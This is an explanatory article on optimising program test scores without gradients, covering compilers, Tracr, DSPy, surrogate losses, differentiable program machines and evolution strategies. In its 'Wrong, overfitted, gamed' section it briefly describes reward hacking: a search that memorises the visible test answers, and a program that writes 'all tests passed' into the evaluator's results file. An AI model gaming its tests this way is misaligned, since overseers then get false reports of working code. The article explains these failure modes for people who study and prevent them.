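# Optimising a program's test score without gradients, and how such scores get gamed

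## What a compiled program's score measures

In automatic program search, a computer produces many versions of a program, tries each one, and keeps or adjusts the better ones. It usually ranks them by a test score, which is how often a version gives the right answer on inputs whose answers are already known. This score changes in jumps, so the standard method for training neural networks doesn't work on it. A program can also score high without doing what its author wanted.

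### From source code to a score

A program starts as source code, text in a programming language such as C or Python that people can read and write. A processor, the chip that carries out a computer's instructions, cannot execute that text directly. A compiler is the software that closes the distance: Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The New Compiler Stack*, describe its task as translating human-readable source code into efficient machine-executable programs. The result is an executable, and running it means letting the processor carry out its instructions on some input. (Python programs usually go through an interpreter, which translates and executes in one go. For scoring purposes the difference hardly matters.)

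A program with a syntax error, such as a missing bracket, will not compile or load, so it fails every test. In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) found such errors in about 59% of the programs that the language model GPT-3 wrote for the easiest APPS problems. The rate was about 3% for GPT-Neo, a much smaller model that they had trained on similar problems.

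SEBoK's *Test Cases (glossary)* (2025) defines a test case, in engineering, as a set of inputs, execution conditions and expected results, such as an input of 8, a one-second time limit and an expected answer of 1. The evaluator is all the code and machinery that compiles a program, runs it on the inputs, and compares its output with the expected results. It normally works inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, because a program nobody has read might damage the machine it runs on. Chen, Tworek and colleagues built a sandbox for this reason in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021).

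Functional accuracy, or simply the score, is the share of test cases on which the program gives the required output. For a program P and C test cases, each with an input x and a right answer y:

score = (number of test cases where P(x) = y) / C

*OpenClassGen* (2025) calls this fraction the "pass rate", and Hendrycks and colleagues average it over many problems. Much published work, including *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), uses a stricter measure that counts a program as correct only if it passes every test. The choice makes a large difference. On the easiest APPS problems, GPT-Neo's programs passed 14.7% of the test cases, but only 3.9% of the programs passed all of theirs. Chen and colleagues avoided the fraction when reporting their own results. The fraction is still attractive for a search because it ranks a program that passes seven tests out of ten above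 one that passes four, while the strict measure gives both zero.

Programs are scored by running them because a task usually has many correct programs, most of which look nothing like the reference solution. Comparing a program's text with the reference would be safer and take less computation, but it is a poor test of correctness. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones on BLEU, a measure of textual overlap from machine translation. Hendrycks and colleagues found that BLEU rose as problems got harder, even though the models solved fewer of them.

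The intended goal is still a program that serves its purpose across all the inputs and conditions of real use. Tests cover a sample of these, and nobody wants the test score for its own sake.

### A threshold and a table

Suppose the goal is a program that outputs 1 for every whole number from 7 upwards and 0 for every smaller one. The search has access to ten tests, called the visible tests, which are the numbers 1 to 10 with their correct outputs (0 for 1 to 6, and 1 for 7 to 10).

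Candidate A is a rule with one adjustable constant, t. It returns 1 when the input x exceeds t, and 0 otherwise. With t = 6.5, it is correct on every input, including those outside the tests. Candidate B is a table of the ten test answers, and it returns 0 for any input that isn't in the table.

| Candidate | Score on 1 to 10 (visible) | Score on 11 to 20 (held out) |
|---|---|---|
| A, with t = 6.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
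| A, with t = 3.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| B, the table | 1.0 | 0 |

A with t = 6.5 and B have the same results on the ten visible tests, so a search that uses only those results has no grounds for preferring one to the other. The held-out tests, which are the numbers 11 to 20, separate the two completely, but the search never receives their results.

A set of tests, even a held-out one, can catch only the mistakes that its inputs trigger. In the middle row, where t = 3.5, candidate A wrongly answers 1 for 4, 5 and 6. The held-out tests miss this because every number from 11 to 20 has the same right answer, so a program that always answered 1 would do just as well on them. Candidate B, although empty, happens to be right about zero and every negative number.

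### Two other things that people compile

Researchers also use "compile" for two operations unrelated to executables, and the distinction between score and goal applies to both.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler of the same name that translates programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. Weights are large arrays of numbers that determine the network's behaviour, and training normally sets them. The programs are written in RASP, a small language that *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) introduced as an abstract description of what a transformer can compute. RASP programs work on whole sequences, and their operations correspond roughly to a transformer's parts. Tracr turns an elementwise operation, which changes each item in the sequence by itself, into a feed-forward layer. It turns a select-aggregate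 operation, which picks out certain other positions for each position and averages the values there, into an attention layer, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions.

The Tracr paper's running example computes the fraction of letters so far in a string that are "x". A feed-forward layer marks each x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and an attention layer then averages the marks. To compile the program, Tracr builds a graph of its operations, determines which values each one can take, translates the operations separately, and assigns the resulting pieces to layers. It uses an intermediate language, Craft, between RASP and the finished weights, much like assembly language between source code and machine code.

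Lindner and colleagues built Tracr to produce networks whose inner workings they already knew, so that they could check tools for explaining networks. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) point out in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* that Tracr's weights are sparse and orderly, unlike the dense weights that training produces. Researchers still use Tracr to compile RASP programs, as in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026).

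When an elementwise operation maps symbols to symbols, Tracr implements it as a lookup table over the symbols that can occur. Compiling candidate A from the threshold example for a vocabulary of only the numbers 1 to 10, as symbols, therefore produces weights that in effect hold ten answers, as B does. B is a bad program because its table stops at 10 while the intended goal covers larger numbers, not because it uses a table.

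Thurnherr and Riesen trained a model to reverse Tracr by recovering the RASP program from the weights, and their results show that "getting the program right" can mean several things. When the model wrote whole programs unaided, 26% matched the original text exactly, 91% compiled, and 73% were functionally equivalent to the original, meaning they gave the same outputs for the same inputs. Most of the equivalent programs would therefore have failed a text comparison, and a fair number of the programs that compiled did the wrong thing. Elsewhere in the paper, they used a test score to decide which of 10,000 generated programs shared a function, sensibly counting programs as the same if they agreed on 1,000 input sequences.

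*DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) treats a chain of calls to a language model as a program, in a loose sense of the word. One step might search for relevant passages and another might answer a question from them. Each call needs a prompt, the text the model receives, which people usually write by trial and error. The DSPy compiler takes the chain, a few training examples and a metric, such as whether the final answer matches the expected one exactly. In the simplest version, it runs the chain on the examples, keeps the runs whose output satisfies the metric, and puts them into the prompts as worked demonstrations. In one case study, GPT-3.5's results went from 33% to 82% after compiling.

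Unlike an ordinary compiler or Tracr, DSPy's compiler can't work without a test, because it uses the metric to choose its output. Any flaw in the metric therefore affects the compilation itself.

### Derivatives and the two gaps

A derivative is a slope, meaning how much a quantity changes, per unit, when one setting changes very slightly. Gradient descent uses slopes to reduce an error. Take the quantity (t − 6.5)², which is smallest at t = 6.5 and has the derivative 2(t − 6.5). At t = 3.5 the derivative is −6, so the quantity falls as t rises. Moving t against the slope by a tenth of its size gives 4.1, where the derivative is −4.8, and the next step gives 4.58. Each step brings t closer to 6.5 without guessing. A neural network has millions or billions of weights instead of one setting, and the gradient is the list of derivatives, one for each weight. The network's error, called the loss,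 measures how far its predictions are from the right answers. As Patel (2023) explains in *Neural Network Training and Non-Differentiable Objective Functions*, this method requires every part of the model, and the loss, to be differentiable, meaning that each has a usable slope.

(The toy loss above cheats, of course. It has the answer, 6.5, written into it. A real search has only the ten test results, and a count of passes moves in jumps as t changes.)

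Ordinary algorithms have a similar problem. *Compiling to linear neurons* (Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues, 2025) observes that discrete algorithms, those built from yes-or-no choices, are not obviously differentiable, so they cannot simply be added to a network that learns by gradient descent. Its language, Cajal, compiles a restricted class of such programs into a differentiable form. *Compiling to transformers* extends Cajal to transformers, so that a program can fix part of the network's behaviour while training supplies the rest; earlier compilers required the program to specify all of it. Although the compiled program is differentiable, its score still changes in jumps because it counts passed tests.

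The common workaround is to optimise a surrogate loss, a differentiable quantity that stands in for the score. The standard one is cross-entropy, a penalty that shrinks as the model puts more probability on the right answer. The first gap is between this loss and the score, since training can lower the loss without changing the score. In Patel's example, software reads words in photographs and is scored by edit distance, the number of single-character corrections needed to turn its output into the right word. Once the word is right, the edit distance is zero, but cross-entropy keeps penalising the model until it is very confident about each letter. Patel also shows two wrong readings with the same edit distance and very different cross-entropy.

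The second gap is between the score and the intended goal, and candidate B is an example of it. Patel's thesis aims to narrow the first gap and explicitly assumes that the evaluation metric captures what the user wants. Treating the two gaps separately is reasonable for many purposes, but even a perfect solution to Patel's problem would leave B with its score of 1.0. So would black-box optimisation, which uses only the score's values and needs no surrogate.

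The width of the second gap depends a good deal on the tests. HumanEval, Chen and colleagues' set of 164 programming problems, averages 7.7 tests per problem. An enlarged version, HumanEval+, adds roughly 764 more to each. *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* (2025) cites the finding that results drop when the test suite grows, which can happen even if the programs are unchanged.

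Hendrycks and colleagues read the 12 GPT-Neo programs that had passed problems with only two test cases, and found that eight were wrong. Several two-test problems have only "YES" and "NO" as possible answers, so a program can easily pass by luck. They put the false-positive rate below 1% because they divided the eight by the nearly 900 two-test problems that the model had failed to solve. That is a fair measure of noise in a benchmark, but for someone who wants to use the programs that passed, the relevant error rate is two in three.

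### Wrong, overfitted, gamed

A program can fall short of its goal in ways that call for different remedies, and people often run them together.

Candidate A, with t = 3.5, is wrong. It scores 0.7, and the missing 0.3 comes from real mistakes. A search that raises the score by changing t will fix them.

An overfitted program fits its tests in a way that fails on other inputs. It may still be a genuine attempt to implement the rule. If the visible tests had left out 7 and 8, A with t = 8.5 would pass all eight remaining tests and still get those two numbers wrong. Adding tests for 7 and 8 would reveal the errors, but further searching on the same tests would not.

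Gaming a score, also called reward hacking, means raising it in a way that does not serve the intended goal. Neither term implies a motive. A blind search that finds B by chance has gamed the score as much as a programmer who typed in the ten answers to pass an inspection. B is also overfitted, since its correct answers above zero end where its table ends. But a program can game the score without overfitting. For example, a program could ignore its input and write "all tests passed" into the file where the evaluator keeps its results. Such a program hasn't adapted to the ten test numbers and may get them all wrong. Adding the numbers 11 to 20 to the tests would expose B but would not stop this program, because it exploits a fault in the evaluator.

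## Why the score has no gradient, and what differentiable substitutes offer

Candidate A, the rule that returns 1 when x exceeds t, has a single setting, so its whole score on the ten visible tests fits in one line. At t = 3.2 the rule wrongly returns 1 for 4, 5 and 6, and it scores 0.7. At t = 3.3 or t = 3.9 it makes the same three mistakes and scores 0.7 again. When t reaches 4 the answer for 4 becomes right, and the score jumps to 0.8. For t from 0 up to, but not including, 11:

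score(t) = 1 − |⌊t⌋ − 6| / 10

where ⌊t⌋ is t rounded down to a whole number. The graph is a staircase that climbs from 0.4 to 1.0, stays there while t is between 6 and 7, and descends again.

The derivative at a point is the value that (score(t + h) − score(t)) / h approaches as h shrinks to zero. At t = 3.2, a step of h = 0.001 leaves the score unchanged, so the ratio is zero, and it stays zero for every smaller h. At t = 4, a small step to the right also gives zero, but a step of 0.001 to the left gives 100, a step of 0.0001 gives 1,000, and the ratio keeps growing without limit. The derivative is therefore zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it does not exist. Huang, Zhai and colleagues (2021) make the same observation in *MetricOpt* about the error rate of an image classifier, whose gradient is "zero almost everywhere".

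Gradient descent subtracts a fraction of the slope from t. At t = 3.2 the slope is zero, so t stays there however long the algorithm runs. The slope is also zero at t = 9.5, where the score is again 0.7 but t needs to go down instead of up. Adding more tests doesn't fix this. With a thousand tests, the steps in the score could be a thousandth high and look like a ramp from a distance, but the slope would still be zero at nearly every point.

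### Where the slopes disappear

When a language model writes the program, the settings are the model's weights, and several operations lie between a weight and the score. The chain rule calculates the slope of the whole sequence by multiplying the slopes of the individual operations. If one operation has a slope of zero, the product is zero, and if one has no slope, the product is undefined. One of these problems occurs at three places between the weights and the test score.

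The model writes text in tokens, which are pieces about the size of a short word. At each position it computes a probability for every token it knows, and these probabilities do change smoothly with the weights. Then the software has to pick one. Suppose the model gives 0.60 to ">" and 0.40 to ">=", and the software always takes the likelier. Raising 0.60 to 0.61 produces exactly the same program. (Picking at random, in proportion to the probabilities, makes the average score over many programs change smoothly, and some black-box methods rely on this. The score of any one program still jumps.)

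Compiling and executing the program also break the chain of derivatives. A derivative describes the effect of a very small change, but a program's text can't change by less than one character, and the whole numbers inside a running program can't change by less than one. *Compiling to Recurrent Neurons* (Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a loop that blurs an image n times. The result has no obvious derivative with respect to n, because a loop can run two or three times but not 2.001 times.

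The last break is the comparison of the program's output with the right answer. It returns 1 for a match and 0 for anything else, so if the answer is 42, outputs of 41 and 7,000,000 both score 0.

Repairing one break leaves the product broken at the other two, and most of the substitutes below repair only one or two.

### Lack of a slope and real difficulty

A missing derivative is sometimes only a minor problem. Candidate A has eleven distinct behaviours on its ten tests, so scoring it at the eleven values t = 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, ..., 10.5 finds the best one.

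Optimising a score directly can become hard when a program has many settings. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results, and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold. Its number of wrong answers is called the 0-1 loss, because each example counts as 0 if right and 1 if wrong. If some choice of weights gets every example right, standard methods find one quickly. Otherwise, finding the weights with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. In the worst case, even a rough answer is hard to find. Guruswami and Raghavendra, and independently Feldman and colleagues, proved in 2006 that even when some linear rule is right on 99% of the examples, it is NP-hard to find one that is right on 51%, when guessing gets 50%.

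These theorems concern worst-case sets of examples, and real data is often much easier. They also apply to every method, so switching from gradients to random search does not avoid the difficulty of minimising the 0-1 loss.

### Whether the search has to be black-box

If running the evaluator is the only way to learn about a test score, then optimising the exact score requires black-box methods almost by definition, because a search can use only the score's values. But one can instead optimise a smooth substitute and check the score afterwards, which is how people train nearly all image classifiers and begin training language models. (Averaging the score over random noise gives another smooth quantity, and it needs only score values; the next section covers it.) How well this works depends on how closely the substitute follows the score.

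For classification, mathematicians have a fairly complete answer. Take a yes-or-no question and an input for which the right answer is yes with probability η, since real data is noisy and identical inputs can have different answers. The model gives yes a probability p. Its average cross-entropy on this input is

−η ln p − (1 − η) ln(1 − p)

and setting the derivative to zero gives p = η. If η is 0.7, the best p is 0.7, so the model answers yes and is wrong 30% of the time, which no other answer could improve on. The p that minimises cross-entropy is above one half exactly when yes is the better answer. A loss with this property, that minimising it for each input also minimises the chance of error there, is called classification-calibrated.

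Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe gave a simple test for calibration in 2006. It applies to losses that are convex functions of the margin m, meaning that their graphs never bend downwards. The margin is positive when the model's answer is right and grows with its confidence. Such a loss is calibrated exactly when its slope at m = 0 exists and is negative. Cross-entropy, which in this notation is ln(1 + e^−m), passes with a slope of −1/2, and the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), passes with a slope of −1. The similar function max(0, −m) fails because it has a corner at m = 0 and so has no slope there.

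Gradient descent minimises a convex loss quickly, but calibration guarantees that the minimum gives the fewest errors only if the model is flexible enough to give every input its own best p. A linear classifier isn't, so there is no contradiction with the hardness results. Suppose a model has one weight w and answers yes when w·x is positive, and there are four examples: three with x = 1 and the answer yes, and one with x = 10 and the answer no. Any positive w gets three of the four right. Cross-entropy is smallest at w ≈ −0.16, which gets only the fourth example right, because that example's large x makes a wrong answer on it very confident, and a confident wrong answer adds a large loss. Gradient descent therefore settles on a weight that makes three errors, when any positive weight would make one.

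Large neural networks are much closer to the flexible case, which is part of why cross-entropy works well for them. But for a model that writes programs, "error" in the theorem refers to whatever the loss compares. If training compares the model's tokens with those of a reference program, calibration applies to predicting the next token correctly and guarantees nothing about how many tests the program passes.

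### Softening the choices

Another approach keeps the original computation but replaces each hard choice inside it with a gradual one. In candidate A, the hard choice is whether x exceeds t. The function 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − t)/τ)) approximates this choice by rising smoothly from 0 to 1 as x passes t, and the temperature τ sets how gradual the rise is. With τ = 1, t = 3.2 and an input of 4, the slope with respect to t is about −0.21, which is large enough for gradient descent, but the output is 0.69, far from the 1 that the real rule gives. With τ = 0.01, the output is practically 1, but the size of the slope is less than 10⁻³². In general, the closer the soft version is to the real choice, the smaller its slope away from the jump.

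The Gumbel-softmax method applies the idea to a choice among many options, such as tokens. It starts from a known sampling trick, which adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each option's probability and takes the option with the largest total. This selects each option with exactly its own probability. The method then replaces that selection with a weighted mixture of all the options. The option with the largest total gets the most weight, and a temperature again controls how much. People usually lower the temperature during training.

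Straight-through estimators are cruder. The program makes the hard choice as normal, but slopes are calculated as if the choice were a smooth operation. For candidate A, the slope can be calculated as if the output were x − t, which gives −1 with respect to t. The loss here is the sum of squared differences between outputs and right answers. At t = 3.2 three tests are wrong, each by 1, so the estimated slope of the loss is 3 × 2 × (−1) = −6, and a step of a tenth of that size moves t to 3.8. The next steps move t to 4.4, 4.8, 5.2, 5.4, 5.6, 5.8 and 6.0, where every test passes and the estimated slope is zero.

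The made-up derivative works here, but the example is an easy one because raising t can only turn outputs from 1 to 0, so the derivative always has the right sign. In a large network, one weight may push different outputs in different directions through many other choices. People use the method because it often works, but in such a network there is no general guarantee that the direction it gives is an improvement.

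Neither technique gets a gradient through a compiler. A neural network can accept a mixture that is 60% ">" and 40% ">=" because it represents tokens as lists of numbers and can average them, but a C compiler can't accept such a mixture. A straight-through estimator does give the compiler an actual token, but it also needs a slope to send back from the test result, and the compiler, the processor and the comparison don't provide one.

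### Programs with slopes

The remaining option is to make the machine that runs the program differentiable. In *Adaptive Neural Compilation*, Bunel, Desmaison and colleagues (2016) designed a simple computer with a memory of M whole numbers, some registers (slots for the values in current use), and an instruction register that holds the current line number. At each step, a controller reads the line number and issues a command consisting of an instruction, two registers to take arguments from, and a register for the result.

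To make this differentiable, they replaced every value with a probability for each value it could have. Suppose a register holds 3 with probability 0.9 and 4 with probability 0.1, and the instruction is "add one" with probability 0.8 and "subtract one" with probability 0.2. The result is 4 with probability 0.72, 2 with probability 0.18, 5 with probability 0.08 and 3 with probability 0.02. These probabilities are computed by multiplying and adding, so they have gradients with respect to the controller's settings.

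The compiler turns each line of an ordinary program into one row of the controller's weights. At the start, all the probabilities are in effect 0 or 1, so the soft machine goes through the same steps as the original program. Gradient descent then changes the weights to lower a loss with four parts. One part compares the final memory with the right answer. The other three penalise the program for not halting within the allowed number of steps, for each extra step, and for stopping while the memory is still wrong. Starting from a working program matters a lot because, as Bunel and colleagues point out, machines of this kind are hard to train from scratch and need many random restarts.

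They wanted to make correct programs faster. One example program finds the k-th entry of a linked list, a chain in which each entry records where the next one is. In general a program has to follow the chain, but if all the lists it meets in practice lie in order in memory, it could go straight to the right place. Gradient descent on sample lists might find this shortcut, and they report a high success rate at producing programs tuned to their data in this way. However, the memory alone takes M² probabilities, an instruction with two arguments has to consider every pair of values, and M has to exceed the number of lines in the program. They also require correctness only on the kinds of input in the samples, so a shortcut for ordered lists is allowed to fail on a disordered one, which is fine as long as the samples match real use.

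#### Repairing a program by gradient descent

*Gradient-Based Program Repair* (Silva, Thorén and Monperrus, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of gradients with search over program text. It uses Tracr, which compiles RASP programs into transformer weights. A buggy program becomes a transformer with the same bug, and ordinary training on correct input-output pairs can then adjust the weights until the transformer behaves correctly.

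They took six RASP programs, including ones for sorting a sequence, reversing it, and counting how often each item occurs, and made between one and five changes to introduce bugs. In the counting program, one change replaced "equal to" with "greater than or equal to", which inflated most of the counts. Half of the resulting 1,466 buggy programs got no more than 2% of their test outputs right. Each program had 50,000 input-output pairs, with 80% used for training, 10% for deciding when to stop, and 10% for held-out tests. They used cross-entropy as the loss and measured success by the share of held-out sequences that the transformer got exactly right.

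For five of the six programs, training brought most of the buggy versions to near-perfect accuracy, including many that had started near zero. Buggy versions of the sixth, which sorts items by frequency, improved, but most stayed short of perfect. Silva and colleagues suggest that the shape of its loss may make gradient descent difficult, or that the repair would need a different network structure.

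They compared this with two searches over the program text. One tried every possible sequence of changes, shortest first. The other was genetic programming, which keeps the better programs, changes them at random and repeats, here with a budget of 1,000 programs for each bug. A repair counted if the result was right on at least 99% of the held-out tests. For bugs made with a single change, the exhaustive search repaired all of them, and both text searches clearly beat gradient descent up to two changes. The order reversed for the most heavily damaged programs:

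| Method | Repaired, four changes | Repaired, five changes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on the weights | 45.4% | 33.6% |
| Genetic programming | 38.1% | 29.1% |
| Exhaustive search | 34.9% | 26.1% |

Silva and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Each additional change multiplies the number of combinations that a text search has to go through, whereas one gradient step adjusts every weight at once and so works on all the faults together. The text searches even had an unfair advantage, since they used the same kinds of change that had created the bugs. Gradient descent was also faster on these bugs, but it ran on part of a graphics processor while the text searches ran on ordinary processors, so the comparison of running times depends on the hardware.

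Gradient descent's need for data is a bigger obstacle to using this result elsewhere. With fewer than 5,000 input-output pairs, the text searches did better at every level of damage. Gradient descent matched them on the heavily damaged programs at about 10,000 pairs and did clearly better than both from about 25,000. HumanEval, by comparison, averages fewer than eight tests per problem. Anyone with a correct version of the program can generate as many pairs as they like, as Silva and colleagues did, but they rarely need the repair.

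The result is also a set of weights, and turning these back into readable code is an unsolved problem. Training can't fix a bug if the fix needs a part that the compiled network lacks, such as another attention head. And the method depends on a compiler that translates programs into weights exactly, which Silva and colleagues say doesn't exist for a general language like Python. Lindner and colleagues, who made Tracr, thought it unlikely that anyone would ever use it to compile even a fully featured language model.

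#### Writing part of the network by hand

Cajal has a more modest aim, which is to let people program one part of a network and train the rest. In *Compiling to linear neurons*, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues represent true as the pair (1, 0) and false as (0, 1). An "if" then returns the first number times the result of one branch, plus the second number times the result of the other. When a trained network supplies a condition between true and false, such as (0.8, 0.2), the output is a blend with a slope with respect to both branches and the condition.

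Their first experiment used images of handwritten digits. The task was to return the image unchanged if it showed a 1, and otherwise to turn it into a 1. They built the "if" into one network, which had to learn only how to recognise a 1 and how to draw one. A plain network with the same number of adjustable weights, 627,200, had to learn everything. After training on up to 60,000 pairs of images, the plain network drew the same 1 whatever it received. The network with the built-in condition learned to return real 1s almost unchanged, and it did better across the learning rates and batch sizes they tried. When it mishandled a 1 that looked like a 2, they could inspect the part that made the decision and confirm that it had misclassified the digit. They then corrected the error by adding a penalty for such misclassifications.

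The loop that blurs an image n times is a little harder to make differentiable. *Compiling to Recurrent Neurons* represents the count as a list with a 1 in the position for n and 0 elsewhere, multiplies each entry by the result of running the loop that many times, and adds the products. If one pass gives (0, 3) and two passes give (6, 0), then a list with 0.5 in the positions for one and two passes gives (3, 1.5). A small change to the list now has a small effect on the result, and a list with a single 1 gives exactly the same result as the original loop.

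In the experiment, the network had to read a digit and blur the image that many times. The network with the compiled loop learned to do this, while a plain one blurred every image by roughly the same amount. But Velez-Ginorio and colleagues also tested a version that kept only the general arrangement of inputs and outputs and replaced the loop's compiled coefficients with random numbers, and it learned about as well. So in this task the correct loop can't explain the advantage over the plain network, and the arrangement seems to have been enough. In a second task, which blurred only odd digits, the correct version did better, partly because it could return even digits unchanged. The compiled loop ran for at most ten passes and was unstable early in training, because repeating a blur that is slightly too strong makes the numbers grow very large.

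*Compiling to transformers* applies the approach to a transformer's attention head, using a program that conditionally reverses a sequence. The programs in all these cases are tiny, and a surrogate loss still replaces the comparison with the right answer. The networks in both image experiments trained on the average difference between pixels rather than the number of correct images.

### Learning the shape of the score

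One can also leave the evaluator as it is, record some scores, and train a second network to predict the score from the settings. This provides a gradient without requiring a smooth program, because the second network is differentiable. Huang and colleagues did this for image classifiers in *MetricOpt*.

They froze a trained classifier and tuned only a small set of added settings that adjust its internal signals (128 in the main experiment), because predicting a score from millions of weights would have taken far too much data. While an ordinary optimiser tuned these settings for 200 steps, they measured the real error rate at about ten steps and interpolated it for the others, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. A small network then learned to predict the error rate from the settings. After many such runs, they used its predictions together with the usual cross-entropy gradients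 to tune a classifier.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the error rate fell from 7.51% with cross-entropy alone to 6.63%. A control experiment tuned the same settings with cross-entropy, measured the real error at every step, and kept the best result, which was 7.19%. Picking the best step of the cross-entropy run therefore accounts for about a third of the gain, and the predicted score seems to have led to settings that cross-entropy would not have reached.

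The gain was much larger where cross-entropy was a poor substitute for the score, as with the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a classifier ranks the true examples of a category above the others. Cross-entropy training gave 84.6%, and adding the learned predictor raised this to 95.7%. But a hand-designed surrogate loss for this measure reached 94.2% without any predictor. Someone who knows the formula for the score and takes the time to design a loss around it can therefore get most of the improvement without a learned predictor.

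Other researchers use measurements of the real score to adjust the shape of the surrogate loss during training. Huang and colleagues argue that such adaptive surrogates are bound to fall short because they still optimise a relaxed version of the score, but their own results are less clear-cut. The adaptive method they tested on CIFAR-10 reached 6.79%, not far behind MetricOpt, and on one of their two non-image datasets a learned surrogate slightly beat MetricOpt on one of three measures (0.7808 against 0.7758).

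MetricOpt also relies partly on black-box methods. It has to run the evaluator to get its measurements, and it chooses each step by trying small random changes and comparing their predicted scores, a technique from evolution strategies. Using the predictor without cross-entropy gave nearly as good a result but took over five times as long. The predictor learns from settings close to an already good classifier, so there is little reason to trust it far from them. Huang and colleagues found that the size of its prediction errors correlated closely with the final error rate. Applying this approach to a program-writing model would require test scores for many versions of the model, with each score averaged over many generated programs.

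### How a substitute misleads

Calibration describes only the lowest point of a loss, so the score can get worse as the loss falls towards it. Suppose a model answers three yes-or-no questions and gives the right answers probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.01. An answer counts as correct when the right option's probability is above 0.5, so the accuracy is 2/3. The cross-entropy, which is the sum of −ln p over the right answers, is 0.67 + 0.67 + 4.61 = 5.95. If further training moves all three probabilities to 0.49, the cross-entropy falls by nearly two thirds, to 2.14, but the accuracy drops to zero.

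Most of the original loss came from the third answer, so moving its probability from 0.01 to 0.49 reduces the loss by 3.89, while pushing the other two just below 0.5 adds only 0.04 each. This is an improvement in one sense, because the model is no longer confidently wrong about anything, and further training may well carry all three past 0.5. But stopping at this point leaves a worse classifier, even though the loss has fallen steadily. With more than two possible answers the damage could be smaller, since 0.49 may still be the largest probability. When the real score is quick to compute, measuring it during training and keeping the best-scoring version is an easy safeguard.

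The Tracr decompiler was trained on a substitute that undervalues good programs. Thurnherr and Riesen trained their model to reproduce the original program token by token, and they chose its size and other details by token accuracy, the share of tokens that match the original at the same position. They acknowledge that the practical value of this measure is unclear. Of the programs the model wrote freely, 73% were functionally equivalent to the original but only 26% were identical to it, so nearly half behaved correctly but were wrong by the training standard. In one case, the only difference between the original and the copy was that one used the absolute value of x and the other used "x if x is positive, otherwise 0". These expressions always agree at that point in the program because the values there are counts, which can't be negative.

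Thurnherr and Riesen also tested the model the way it trains, predicting each token from the preceding tokens of the original program instead of from its own earlier output. About 85% of the programs then had at least 90% of their tokens right, and 30% matched the original exactly, compared with 26% when the model wrote freely. But only 60% would compile, compared with 91% in free writing, and only 41% were functionally equivalent to the original, compared with 73%. The programs are 20 to 48 tokens long, so 90% accuracy can leave several wrong tokens, and one may be enough to break the program. Their explanation is that a model that predicts from its own earlier lines can stay consistent with them. If it has defined two variables in an unusual order, it can still use them correctly later, whereas a model that predicts only from the original's lines produces a mixture of two different programs.

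The comparison is a little artificial, since nobody who already had the answer would use the decompiler. Still, executing the programs reverses, by a wide margin, the order in which exact matching ranks the two ways of running the model.

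## Estimating a direction of improvement from scores alone

Candidate A's score is flat around t = 3.2, so its derivative there gives no direction, but two scores from further away do. The score is 0.9 at t = 5.2 and 0.5 at t = 1.2. Dividing the difference of 0.4 by the distance of 4 gives a slope of 0.1, whose positive sign correctly indicates that raising t improves the score. With a closer pair, t = 3.3 and t = 3.1, both scores are 0.7, so the estimated slope is 0.

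Methods for larger programs make this kind of comparison at random, for many settings at once. Evolution strategies (ES) add noise to the settings, while policy gradients use the randomness in what a language model writes. Both replace the score with an average that changes smoothly, and estimate the slope of that average from score values.

### Smoothing the score

Let ε be a random number from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. ES adds σε to t, where σ sets the size of the noise. The smoothed score is

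J(t) = E[f(t + σε)]

where f is the score and E means the average over the noise. J has no jumps, because moving t slightly only changes the chance of landing on each step of the staircase.

To find its slope, consider a landing point x = t + σε. It contributes f(x) to the average, weighted by the density of the noise there, which is proportional to e^(−(x − t)²/2σ²). Only the density depends on t, since f(x) is the score of one fixed program wherever the noise is centred. Differentiating the density multiplies it by (x − t)/σ², which equals ε/σ, so

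J′(t) = (1/σ) · E[f(t + σε) ε]

With many settings, θ stands for the whole list and ε for a list of independent random numbers, and the formula is the same with θ in place of t. To estimate the slope, the search draws several lists of noise, runs the evaluator on each perturbed version, multiplies each list by the score it earned, averages the results and divides by σ. The formula never uses the evaluator's derivative, so the evaluator can include a compiler. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula for noise of any smooth distribution, and f can be discontinuous as long as its average exists.

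Many implementations score mirrored pairs, θ + σε and θ − σε, and use half the difference between the two scores. The estimate has the same average, but two scores of 0.7 contribute zero instead of two large numbers that cancel only over many draws. This calculation gave the earlier value of 0.1, with σ = 2 and ε = 1.

### Choosing the amount of noise

At t = 3.2 with σ = 0.1, the nearest jump is at t = 3, two standard deviations away. About 95% of mirrored pairs don't reach it and give a slope of zero. The rest give large slopes, which bring the average to 0.054. With σ = 0.01, the jump is twenty standard deviations away, and no realistic number of draws would reach it. With σ = 2, the average slope is 0.082, and over 90% of pairs give a positive slope.

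Too much noise distorts the score. With σ = 5, the smoothed score peaks near t = 8.1, where the real score is only 0.8. A very high threshold still gets six of the ten tests right, while a very low one gets four, so averaging over a wide range favours high values of t. With σ = 2, the peak is near 6.55, where every test passes. ES therefore also optimises a substitute that differs slightly from the real score. Reducing the noise narrows this gap, unlike the one left by cross-entropy, but more pairs then provide no information.

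In *Training Non-Differentiable Networks via Optimal Transport*, Le (2026) measured the same effect in a network whose weights were rounded to 8-bit whole numbers. When the two points of a pair were about 10⁻⁵ from the current settings, 99.5% of pairs had identical losses, compared with 1.6% in a smooth network. At a distance of 10⁻³, only 0.04% were identical.

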